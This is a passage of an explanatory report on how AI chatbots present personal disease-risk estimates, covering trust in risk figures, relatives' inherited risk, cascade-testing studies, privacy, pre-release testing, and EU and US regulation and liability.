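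People with long-term conditions may also rely on a chatbot without fully trusting it. Alzghaibi (2026), in *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, surveyed 475 people in Saudi Arabia with diabetes or high blood pressure, recruited through WhatsApp and Facebook groups. About 67% felt comfortable relying on an LLM chatbot alongside professional care, but only 45% trusted its medical information.

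### When people reject a correct estimate

People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a correct figure. *Experiences of implementation of personalised risk estimates for breast cancer* (Fennell, Abukar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of women who had received a personal risk estimate as part of their care. The women accepted results more easily when they matched what they expected. One woman couldn't quite believe her low estimate because she had lost relatives to cancer. Another dismissed her result because relatives had developed breast cancer despite living in the healthy way her letter recommended.

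Whether they believed the result also depended on who gave it to them. A woman with a very high estimate began to doubt it when her primary care doctor couldn't explain it. Women in *How do women experience a change in their clinically-derived breast cancer risk* trusted even a revised estimate, apparently because they had known the clinic for years, a history that users don't have with a chatbot.

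Some people may reject an estimate because it comes from a computer. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment in which 40% of people signed up for a free stress assessment when a human would do it, compared with 26% when an equally accurate computer would. Trust may also fall with age. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a survey of social media users in Poland, average trust in AI was 4.2 out of 5 among people aged 25 to 34 and 1.8 among those 65 and over. However, Denecke and Gabarron found no clear link with age. If the Polish pattern holds elsewhere, older people, who tend to have the highest ten-year heart risks, are the least likely to believe a chatbot's estimate.

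A family history of breast cancer often makes women doubt a low risk estimate, whereas people tend to play down a high estimate for heart disease. Cowap, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *They are saying it's high, but I think it's quite low*, interviewed 40 people in England after a heart check and showed them video clips of their own appointments. A nurse or assistant had told one woman that her risk was quite high, but she dismissed this because the percentage looked small. A man with a 15% risk would have worried if it had been 30%. Another patient compared the whole thing to a lottery. These patients didn't dispute their numbers, but they didn't think they needed to act on them.

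People who dismiss a high risk estimate may go without a useful drug, and dismissing a low one may lead to unnecessary tests. In *Implementing systematic melanoma risk assessment and risk-tailored surveillance*, a patient with a risk score of 2% asked to keep coming to the skin clinic after the doctor had said there was no need.

Surprise is still a good reason to check a figure, as it was for the Waterloo participants who saw the risk rise when they lowered the weight. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 people a risk estimate, and 50 of the estimates are wrong. Of the 50 people with wrong estimates, 30 are surprised, as are 95 of the 950 with correct ones. So 30 of the 125 surprising estimates are wrong, or 24%, compared with 5% of all estimates. That justifies checking the inputs, even though about three-quarters of the surprising estimates are correct. Twenty people have wrong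 estimates and notice nothing odd.

In *How do women at increased risk of breast cancer make sense of their risk?*, Woof, McWilliams and colleagues recommend that health professionals ask women what they already believe about the disease, since numbers alone rarely change those beliefs. A chatbot could do the same by asking the user whether the figure is what they expected. If a woman replies that it must be too low because her mother had breast cancer, the chatbot can check whether the calculator has already counted her mother's cancer. The Gail model counts it if she entered it, but if she left it out, she was right to doubt the result.

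### From moles and headaches to ten-year risks

None of these studies gave people correct and incorrect risk estimates from a chatbot and then recorded which ones they followed. The skin study comes closest, but its percentages can't be applied to risk estimates because its participants judged photographs of strangers' skin and had nothing at stake. People have strong beliefs about their own health, so they may defer less to a chatbot that estimates their own risk. But they can't see a ten-year risk the way they can see a mole, which may make them defer more.

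Errors in risk estimates also vary in size, whereas a melanoma diagnosis is either right or wrong. A man whose heart-disease risk is 8% loses little if he relies on a figure of 7.5%, but a figure of 3% could lead him to turn down a statin. Studies that count each answer as right or wrong would treat these two errors as the same.

The biggest difference may be whether people can learn from experience how far to trust a chatbot. The patient in Türkiye could compare ChatGPT's answers with her doctor's within days, and a biopsy can show whether a mole is cancer. A man given a risk estimate of 8% can't learn this way, because his own outcome won't show whether the estimate was right. But he can check right away whether the chatbot used his correct age, blood pressure and cholesterol.

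## What relatives are told about their own risk

A daughter who asks a chatbot about her mother's BRCA1 result may want her mother's risk figure explained so she can help her mother understand it, or she may want to know her own risk of breast cancer. Her own risk requires a separate calculation, which starts from the chance that she inherited the variant. People often want both in the same conversation, and a chatbot can easily give the mother's number in answer to a question about the daughter.

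### The untested daughter

Suppose carriers of a variant have a 60% lifetime risk of breast cancer and other women have a 12% risk. (These are round numbers, chosen for the arithmetic.) The daughter of a carrier has a one in two chance of carrying the variant too, so before any test her risk is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 12% = 36%

A chatbot that tells her 60% has treated her as a carrier, and one that tells her 12% has left out her mother's result. The 36% figure is also temporary, because a genetic test would change it to about 60% or about 12%, so it is a poor basis for deciding on preventive surgery when she could take the test first.

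The same sum works for other female relatives, but the chatbot has to know who else has had a test.

| Relative | Chance of carrying the variant | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter, untested | 50% | 36% |
| Daughter, tested negative | 0% | 12% |
| Granddaughter, her parent untested | 25% | 24% |
| Granddaughter, her parent tested positive | 50% | 36% |
| Granddaughter, her parent tested negative | 0% | 12% |

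A son is as likely as a daughter to inherit the variant, but the 36% risk of breast cancer doesn't apply to him because both figures used to calculate it are for women.

Age matters as well. If 40% of carriers and 5% of other women develop the cancer by 60, a daughter who reaches 60 without it is less likely to be a carrier than she was at birth:

(0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 39%

She has also lived through many of the years that the lifetime figures cover. Of the women still well at 60, about 33% of carriers and 7% of non-carriers would later develop the cancer, so her remaining risk is about 17%, less than half of 36%.

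A negative test leaves her with a risk of 12%, not zero, since most women who get breast cancer don't carry a variant like this. She still needs ordinary screening. The result is this reassuring only if the laboratory looked for her mother's variant. If no relative with cancer has been tested, a negative result means much less, because the family's cancers may have a cause the test can't detect.

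### Relatives of someone with a high score

When a risk score combines many factors, a relative's risk can't be calculated simply from the patient's score. A polygenic score, for instance, adds up the small effects of many common genetic variants, and each child inherits a different mixture of them. *Systematic comparison of family history and polygenic risk across 24 common diseases* found that when one person had a high score, on average 33.7% of their parents, siblings and children also had one, as did 19.8% of second-degree relatives, such as grandchildren. Most close relatives of a high scorer therefore don't have a high score, and they would have to get their own score to find out whether they do.

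The scores explained only about 10% of the effect of having an affected parent, sibling or child. A woman who knows her own score should therefore still tell a chatbot about her mother's illness.

Carriers of the same variant, even two sisters, can have different risks. *Polygenic background modifies penetrance of monogenic variants for tier 1 genomic conditions* reports that people with a variant that causes familial hypercholesterolemia (inherited high cholesterol) had about 3.2 times the usual risk of coronary artery disease, but that the rest of their genes also affected that risk.

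### Familial hypercholesterolemia in a family

Each parent, sibling and child of a person with a familial hypercholesterolemia variant usually has a 50% chance of carrying it. But a chatbot can't assume that everyone with very high cholesterol has such a variant. Nanchen, Chaouch and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic Cascade Screening for Familial Hypercholesterolemia*, tested 221 people in Switzerland whose cholesterol levels and medical histories suggested the condition, and found a responsible variant in only 87. *Design of a Controlled Trial of Cascade Screening for Hypercholesterolemia* notes that many small genetic effects may be the cause in some of the others. The 50% figure would not apply to their relatives, who can have a cholesterol test instead.

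When a parent asks a chatbot whether to have a child tested, the right answer depends on the disease. In *Cascade counselling and testing. Recommendations of the European Society of Human Genetics* (2025), de Wert, van El and colleagues support testing children for familial hypercholesterolemia, because there is strong evidence that statins help from the age of eight. They recommend waiting to test for BRCA variants until children can decide for themselves.

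### Training patients to tell their relatives

In cascade testing, a clinic that finds a disease-causing variant in a patient offers the patient's close relatives a test for it, then does the same for the relatives of everyone who tests positive. The clinic usually relies on the patient to tell the relatives.

Most at-risk relatives in the United States are never tested. Bickmore, Blain and Underhill write in the abstract of *Promoting Family Communication for Cascade Cancer Genetic Testing With Relational Agent Role-Play* (2026) that only about 30% of relatives at risk of an inherited cancer learn about it and complete testing. In their introduction, however, 30% is the share who learn about it, so even fewer would complete a test.

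Researchers built GRACE, an animated character with a synthetic voice and a fully scripted conversation, to train cancer patients to tell relatives about inherited cancer risk. GRACE explains the basics of inherited cancer and asks which relative the patient would tell first. The patient then practices with a second character, who plays that relative. At each step the patient chooses from several replies, only one of which is right. After a mistake, the character may take offense and leave, and the patient can try again.

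Thirty Americans with current or past cancer tried GRACE online. They imagined having just learned of a genetic variant that had probably contributed to their cancer. Their average likelihood of telling their immediate family rose from 4.43 to 4.67 out of 5, and their confidence about discussing the result rose from 4.27 to 4.63. Scores on a 19-question test of genetic knowledge barely changed, from 13.3 to 13.7.

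The study of GRACE had no comparison group, and the ratings were already close to the maximum. Participants didn't need a real result to share, so the study can't show whether GRACE leads anyone to tell a relative. Sessions averaged 41 minutes, although the researchers had designed GRACE to take less than 20, and 41 minutes is a long time for somebody in the middle of treatment. Patients who have learned to start the conversation well can still give a relative the wrong risk figure.

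In *Digital genetic counseling services for cascade cardiogenetic testing* (2026), van Lingen, van Till and colleagues discussed inherited heart disease with Dutch patients, relatives and professionals. Many patients felt responsible for giving their relatives correct answers but unable to answer the harder questions. They liked the idea of relatives going straight to a neutral digital source.

### Sending relatives a chatbot

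In *IMPACT-FH Study for Implementing Innovative Family Communication and Cascade Testing Strategies*, Jones, Campbell-Salome and colleagues (2024) offered 175 American patients with a familial hypercholesterolemia variant three ways to inform each adult relative: a packet of letters, a link to a chatbot or a call from a genetic counselor. Patients could choose more than one for the same relative. The chatbot explained the condition and let the relative order a genetic test by mail for $20.

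| Method the patient chose | Adult relatives | Had a genetic or cholesterol test within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Packet | 428 | 23.6% |
| Chatbot | 188 | 30.3% |
| Call from a genetic counselor | 47 | 80.8% |
| None | 1,374 | 2.4% |

The counselor's calls look far more effective than the chatbot, but patients chose which relatives got a call and may have picked those who were already interested. The researchers also relied largely on patients to report which relatives had taken a test, so they probably missed some.

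Only about 9% of the 1,915 adult relatives had a test, mainly because patients chose no method of contacting almost three-quarters of them. A better chatbot would not help relatives who are never sent the link.

Nanchen and colleagues' randomized trial is stronger evidence that digital messages can help, although it did not use a chatbot. In about half of the 87 families, patients got access to a website with ready-made texts and emails they could edit and send. Each message had a link where the relative could consent to a test and choose a clinic. Within six months, 30.4% of relatives in these families had taken a genetic test, compared with 16.7% in the other families. The margin of error is wide, so the true benefit could be small, and only 21 of the 44 patients with access used the website to contact anyone.

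Among the relatives who had the variant, 46% were not taking a cholesterol-lowering drug, so the test could change their treatment. The message that led them to get tested didn't need to include a figure for their heart risk. When a chatbot lacks a relative's age, cholesterol or test result, "you have a one in two chance of carrying this, and here is how to find out" is better than an estimate of that risk.

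### Positive results from an LLM

The BRIDGE chatbot prepared people for a test, but a chatbot could also give people their own positive results, which is harder. *Chatbot for the Return of Positive Genetic Screening Results* (2025) describes an early attempt at this for a South Carolina program that offers free genetic screening to 100,000 people. At the time, the program had returned 33,142 results, of which 588 showed a variant for familial hypercholesterolemia or one of two inherited cancer syndromes.

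The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo the program's website text and genetic counselors' scripts, and told it to use simple words and not to give medical advice. Eight experts rated its answers to 14 questions for two invented patients, a 34-year-old woman with a BRCA1 variant and a 56-year-old man with Lynch syndrome, which raises the risk of bowel and other cancers. The answers averaged 3.86 out of 5, with 4.25 for tone, 3.63 for accuracy about genetics and care, and 3.25 for accuracy about the program.

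In one published answer, the chatbot was asked what counseling and screening would cost and replied that the cost of genetic screening varies widely, although the program's screening is free. In another, about preventive care for people with the man's variant, it suggested that they talk to a counselor about family planning because they could pass the variant to their children. At 56, the man is more likely to have grown children than to be planning a family, but the chatbot did not mention that grown children could be tested now.

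No patients took part, and only one of the eight experts was a genetic counselor. The model is also old now. The researchers plan to add a script, which could state essential facts such as each child's one-in-two chance of carrying the variant. *Patients' and family members' experiences with cascade testing for Lynch syndrome* recommends adding chatbots to a service that also offers counseling, since chatbots alone may not meet families' needs. The thought of a chatbot offering sympathy after bad news upset some of van Lingen and colleagues' participants.

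### Families who look up a survival prediction

Relatives may also consult a prediction tool on behalf of someone who is already ill. An American team of oncologists and data scientists has spent a decade building tools that predict survival and side effects in people with head and neck cancer. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) report in *Healthy skepticism in AI* that doctors around the world now use the public versions to help with decisions, as do patients and their families. The paper gives no numbers, so it's unclear how common this is among families.

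A relative can easily copy a result from these tools, which don't generate text themselves, into a chatbot and ask what it means. The team's doctors attribute people's trust to the tools' good results on data from several international centers. Those results are a sound reason to trust the figures for groups of patients. But Marai and colleagues saw clinicians trust another of the team's medical prediction systems unconditionally, even when the team knew that some of its predictions were wrong. Relatives are even less likely than clinicians to notice such errors.

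Suppose a daughter enters her father's details and reads "45% at five years". The chatbot should explain that about 45 in 100 patients like him are alive five years later. The figure does not mean that he has a 45% chance of a cure or 45% of his life left, and it does not measure her own chance of getting the disease.

### Entering someone else's medical data

To get that prediction, the daughter has to enter her father's diagnosis and perhaps his scan results. In a KFF survey in February and March 2026, 41% of Americans who used AI for health information had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Of those who had uploaded it, 65% were concerned about its privacy. People can choose to risk their own privacy, but the father may not know that his daughter has shared his information.

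The limbic's *ChatGPT use by cancer patients raises privacy fears* reports researchers' warning that public chatbots may store what patients and caregivers enter and use it to train models. A daughter who leaves out her father's name still identifies him by typing "my father" into her own account. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could also mix up their data later and use his cholesterol to estimate her heart risk. It should ask whose data it is receiving and keep each person's data separate.

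In Jones and colleagues' study, a genetic counselor needed the patient's permission to share the result, and about two weeks before the first call, the relative got a letter offering a chance to opt out. An ordinary chatbot has no comparable step. Professionals in the Dutch discussions worried that one relative could pressure another to take a test, or click through the consent pages for them, without anyone at the clinic noticing.

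### When someone does not want to know

A person's genetic results can reveal information about relatives who never asked for it. One Dutch professional described a family in which an uncle carries a variant, the father doesn't want a test and the son does. If the son tests positive for the variant, his father almost certainly carries it too. A chatbot that lets the son order a test should explain this before he decides.

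De Wert and colleagues separate three things people may want to refuse: unsolicited news of a family risk, a test, and the result of a test they have taken. They argue that relatives must hear about the risk before they can decide about testing. The argument is strongest for BRCA variants and familial hypercholesterolemia, where the risk is high and doctors can reduce it. It is much weaker for a moderately high polygenic score. The society advises more caution when the risk is low or treatment can do little.

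If a patient refuses to tell relatives about a serious and avoidable risk, the society accepts that doctors may sometimes override confidentiality. They must first try to get the patient's consent, and they should disclose only what is necessary. The society advises doctors to consult colleagues or an ethics committee instead of deciding alone, so a chatbot shouldn't make that decision.

The patient's wishes matter even more for a prognosis, because knowing her father's chance of survival doesn't protect a daughter from disease. In *Feasibility of Patient- and Caregiver-Reported Outcome Measures in Incurable Cancer*, 85% of caregivers but only 74% of patients wanted as many details as possible about the cancer and its treatment. *Preferences for Communication About Prognosis Among Children With Cancer, Parents, and Oncologists* found that most patients and parents wanted to know the prognosis,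 but several did not. Some of those who did not trusted the doctors to handle it, while others preferred to think only about the near future or wanted to protect their emotional well-being.

*Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness* recommends asking patients what they want to know. A chatbot talking to a relative, such as the patient's daughter, can't ask the patient, but it can ask her whether her father wants to know his chances, and offer to explain his treatment without giving a survival figure. If she looks at the figure anyway and he doesn't want to hear it, she will have to keep it from him.

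## Testing a chatbot before release and the legal duty to explain

Testing only a chatbot's calculations would not reveal that it had presented a mother's risk to her daughter as the daughter's own. Developers therefore also need to check what the chatbot says about the figure and what the listener then believes. EU law and US federal law require much less than that.

### Following a figure from the calculator to the listener

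Testers can start by inventing several hundred patients and relatives and entering each one's details into the real calculator. Some should have no recent blood pressure reading, some should give their cholesterol in the wrong units, and some should have already had a heart attack, in which case the chatbot should give no figure. The testers then ask the chatbot about each person in ordinary language and compare its figure with the calculator's. They should decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept, and set a smaller limit near a treatment threshold.

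Next, they repeat each question and rephrase it as a frightened, hopeful or confused person might. Software can check whether every answer has the right number and time horizon, but people have to judge phrases such as "only 8%". A clean result is weaker evidence than it seems. If a chatbot makes a serious error in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

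If a chatbot makes an error in 1% of conversations, testers have about a 5% chance of seeing 300 in a row without an error. A chatbot that passes such a test could therefore still mislead 100 of its next 10,000 users. The 300 conversations also need to be about different patients, because asking about one patient 300 times mostly tests that patient's case.

Testers collect every sentence about what raises or lowers the person's risk, and clinicians check these causal claims against trials and guidelines. "Your blood-pressure tablets raise your risk" fails, even though QRISK3 gives a higher score to people who take them. A promise that quitting smoking will lower risk must also state the size of the benefit correctly.

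Real patients and relatives then use the chatbot, and they and a comparison group take a teach-back test straight away and again some days later. Researchers could also plant an error, such as a wrong age, in some conversations about fictional patients to see who notices.

Researchers have carried out parts of this test, mostly on different systems.

| Step | Closest published test | What it left out |
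|---|---|---|
| Compare the figure with the calculator | Ferreira Santos and colleagues compared 11 LLMs with SCORE2 | Conversations with patients |
| Repeat and rephrase the question | Yun and colleagues asked eight LLMs paired questions about treatments | Personal risk figures and time horizons |
| Check causal claims | Mumtaz and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's claims with a causal graph | Explanations of risk predictions |
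| Ask users what they learned | Kamihara and colleagues asked young people their cancer risk before and after a scripted chat and a clinic visit | A comparison group |
| Hand over to a clinician | Bean and colleagues tested whether people using three LLMs chose the right level of care | Risk results, and any actual handover |

No published study appears to have tested one chatbot on all five steps. Results from separate studies can't simply be combined, because an LLM that copies figures perfectly may explain them badly. A company that replaces the LLM behind its chatbot needs to repeat the test, though software can do much of the first two steps.

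### When to hand over to a clinician

Ferreira Santos and Dores report that cardiologists rated about 84% of an LLM's answers to basic questions about preventing heart disease as appropriate. They still recommend using LLMs only under a clinician's supervision, because the models often miss details that matter for one person's treatment. A chatbot that talks to patients alone therefore needs rules for when to stop and involve a clinician. Sensible conditions for a handover include:

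- The user has symptoms now, such as chest pain, which call for emergency care and not a ten-year risk.
- The calculator doesn't apply to the user, or an important input is missing.
- The plausible range of the risk includes a treatment threshold.
- The user plans to stop a medicine, refuse a test or have preventive surgery because of the result.
- The user still misunderstands the result after a second explanation.

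Ordinary software can apply the rules about inputs and thresholds. Recognizing symptoms in a rambling message is harder and needs its own test. Testers should count unnecessary handovers as well as missed ones, since a chatbot that sends everybody to a doctor explains very little. With the user's permission, the chatbot should pass on the inputs and the risk figure so that the clinician can check them. This only helps if someone at the clinic reads the message, and a general-purpose chatbot used at home usually isn't connected to a clinic.

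### The EU right to an explanation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation, but that right seldom covers a conversation about disease risk. Under Article 86, it applies when an organization makes a decision about someone based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organization for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

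The 60-year-old man who asks a chatbot about his 8% risk doesn't have this right, because nobody has made a decision about him. He might have it if an insurer charged him more for life insurance because its AI system estimated the same 8% risk. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) notes that Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. Annex III also includes emergency triage, but not heart-risk calculators for patients. AI in medical devices is usually classed as high-risk under Annex I, which Article 86 doesn't cover.

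Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes the right more broadly, as a basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations. The wording of Article 86 doesn't support that for systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Ankolekar also points out a gap in the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Its safeguards cover decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a patient may lose the claim to an explanation if a doctor makes the final decision, even if the doctor simply followed the AI's recommendation.

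*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which include technical documentation and human oversight. They now start on December 2, 2027, for systems listed in Annex III and on August 2, 2028, for those covered by Annex I. The postponement applies to three sections of Chapter III of the EU's AI Act. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which is in another chapter, so it has applied since August 2, 2026, as originally scheduled.

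The right to an explanation may be hard to use before December 2027. Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in one of the postponed sections. The regulation also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An insurer could argue that its system doesn't legally count as high-risk yet or is exempt. A customer could answer that lawmakers changed other dates but not the one for this right. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

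Another duty that began on August 2, 2026 is to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, according to the law firm Cooley. That disclosure doesn't show whether a figure came from QRISK3 or was the LLM's guess.

### Medical-device law in the EU

Medical-device law matters more for a chatbot that gives people their own disease risk. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for the diagnosis, prediction or prognosis of disease. According to Osborne Clarke, an independent organization called a notified body must take part in assessing all devices except some in the lowest risk class. These rules already apply, so risk calculators are regulated despite the delay until August 2028.

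In December 2025, the European Commission proposed taking medical devices out of most of the AI Act. Lawmakers rejected that in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The July regulation instead allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act duties where device law already gives equal protection, and requires it to specify these cases by August 2, 2027. The dispute may continue because a proposed revision of device law would still make the device rules the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing, another law firm.

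### Health information and medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress has excluded some software that supports medical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, gives four conditions for the exclusion:

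- The software doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or a genetic sequence.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or a guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

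Under the fourth condition, companies benefit from explaining their software only if they explain it to professionals. A calculator that shows a doctor a patient's ten-year risk, with the inputs and the equation, could meet all four conditions, but it would fail the third if it made its recommendations to the patient. The CITI Program, a training organization, therefore describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory".

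However, the FDA doesn't review every such product before release. It has decided for now not to enforce the device rules for some software, based on its view of the risks. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA also relaxed enforcement in January for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, but this concerned recommendations to professionals.

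A chatbot can provide general education, such as explaining cholesterol or the meaning of "ten-year risk", without being a medical device. Other answers are harder to classify. If the woman with a 3% risk of breast cancer asks what her figure means, "about 30 in 1,000 women like you" is close to education, but "at 3%, you should take a preventive drug" is a recommendation about her treatment. An LLM can move from education to recommendation within a single answer.

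In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind LLM chatbots. It asked for views on how to assess the devices' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward, but set no new rules. The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency has authority over software that can do a doctor's job.

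### General-purpose chatbots

In both the EU and the United States, a product's legal status depends heavily on what its maker intends it for. A heart-risk app is clearly intended to estimate heart risk, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can say it never meant the chatbot to do this, even though users ask it to. A tested app can therefore face stricter rules than an untested chatbot that gives the same person a less accurate estimate.

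The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would narrow this gap. If a company presents its system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the guidelines treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's examples or advertising promote it. But the May 2026 text is a draft, and even a final version would not be binding. It also concerns high-risk status under the AI Act, which a chatbot that explains heart risk would usually have only if it qualified as a medical device.

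OpenAI's presentation of Health in ChatGPT makes it harder to describe questions about medical records as an unexpected use, because the company invites American users to connect those records. The FDA's guidance for professional software doesn't settle whether that invitation makes any particular answer a device function in the United States.

### The risk model's maker, the chatbot company and the clinic

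The case of the man in Portugal whose risk came out as 7% instead of 11% shows how responsibility can be divided. The risk model's maker is not at fault, because the equation worked. The chatbot company is most obviously to blame, because its system filled in a blood pressure without telling him. If a clinic had set up the chatbot to fill in missing values, the clinic would share the blame. If the error had come from a bug in the calculator, the calculator's maker would be at fault, though the chatbot company might have caught the bug by checking the calculator against published examples.

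Under the AI Act, an organization can take on the developer's legal duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that turns a general-purpose LLM into a heart-risk adviser under its own brand should therefore check whether it legally counts as the developer.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This makes sense for the LLM and its connection to the calculator, which a clinic can't inspect. The clinic is better placed to know whether its patients resemble the people in the risk model's data, and whether anyone will respond when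 the chatbot hands over to staff. Whoever is responsible needs a record of the inputs, the calculator's version and the chatbot's exact words to trace where an error began.

### Why a lawsuit over a risk figure would be hard to win

A video linked from CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* covers a man who sued OpenAI, alleging bad medical advice. Someone who sued over a wrong risk figure would have particular difficulty proving that the figure caused the harm.

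Suppose the man in Portugal relies on the 7%, doesn't take a statin and has a heart attack. If a statin would have cut his 11% risk by a quarter, the chance that it would have prevented his heart attack is

(11 − 8.25) ÷ 11 = 25%

Civil courts in the United States and England usually require a claimant to show that the mistake more likely than not caused the harm. By this calculation he would lose even if nobody disputed the chatbot's error, because the probability that the error caused the harm passes 50% only if treatment would have more than halved the risk. Some American states let patients claim for a lost chance of a better outcome, which would help him, but courts developed that rule for doctors' mistakes.

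### Stricter duties, or more explanations

The difficulty of suing is a good argument for stricter rules before release, since companies may never have to pay damages for wrong risk figures and users can't detect most of them. A company can run the first three steps of the test without waiting years to see who falls ill. Ankolekar argues that an explanation should be judged by whether patients can use it, not whether they received it. A company could meet a legal duty to explain with a page of SHAP values that patients don't understand.

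However, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would have to follow the rules, but such rules could also hurt patients. A company that fears the device rules may remove personal risk figures instead of testing them, and its users would then be told to talk to their doctor instead of getting a clear explanation of a risk of 8 in 100.

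The Chamber supports judging a product by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A chatbot that explains a doctor's calculation would then need less evidence than one that calculates a risk and recommends a drug. A narrower duty could apply whenever a chatbot gives someone a personal risk. The chatbot would have to name the calculator, show the inputs and pass a test against known answers. General explanations would be exempt. The duty would need to cover risks described in words as well as numbers, because a company could otherwise avoid it by replacing "8%" with "fairly low".
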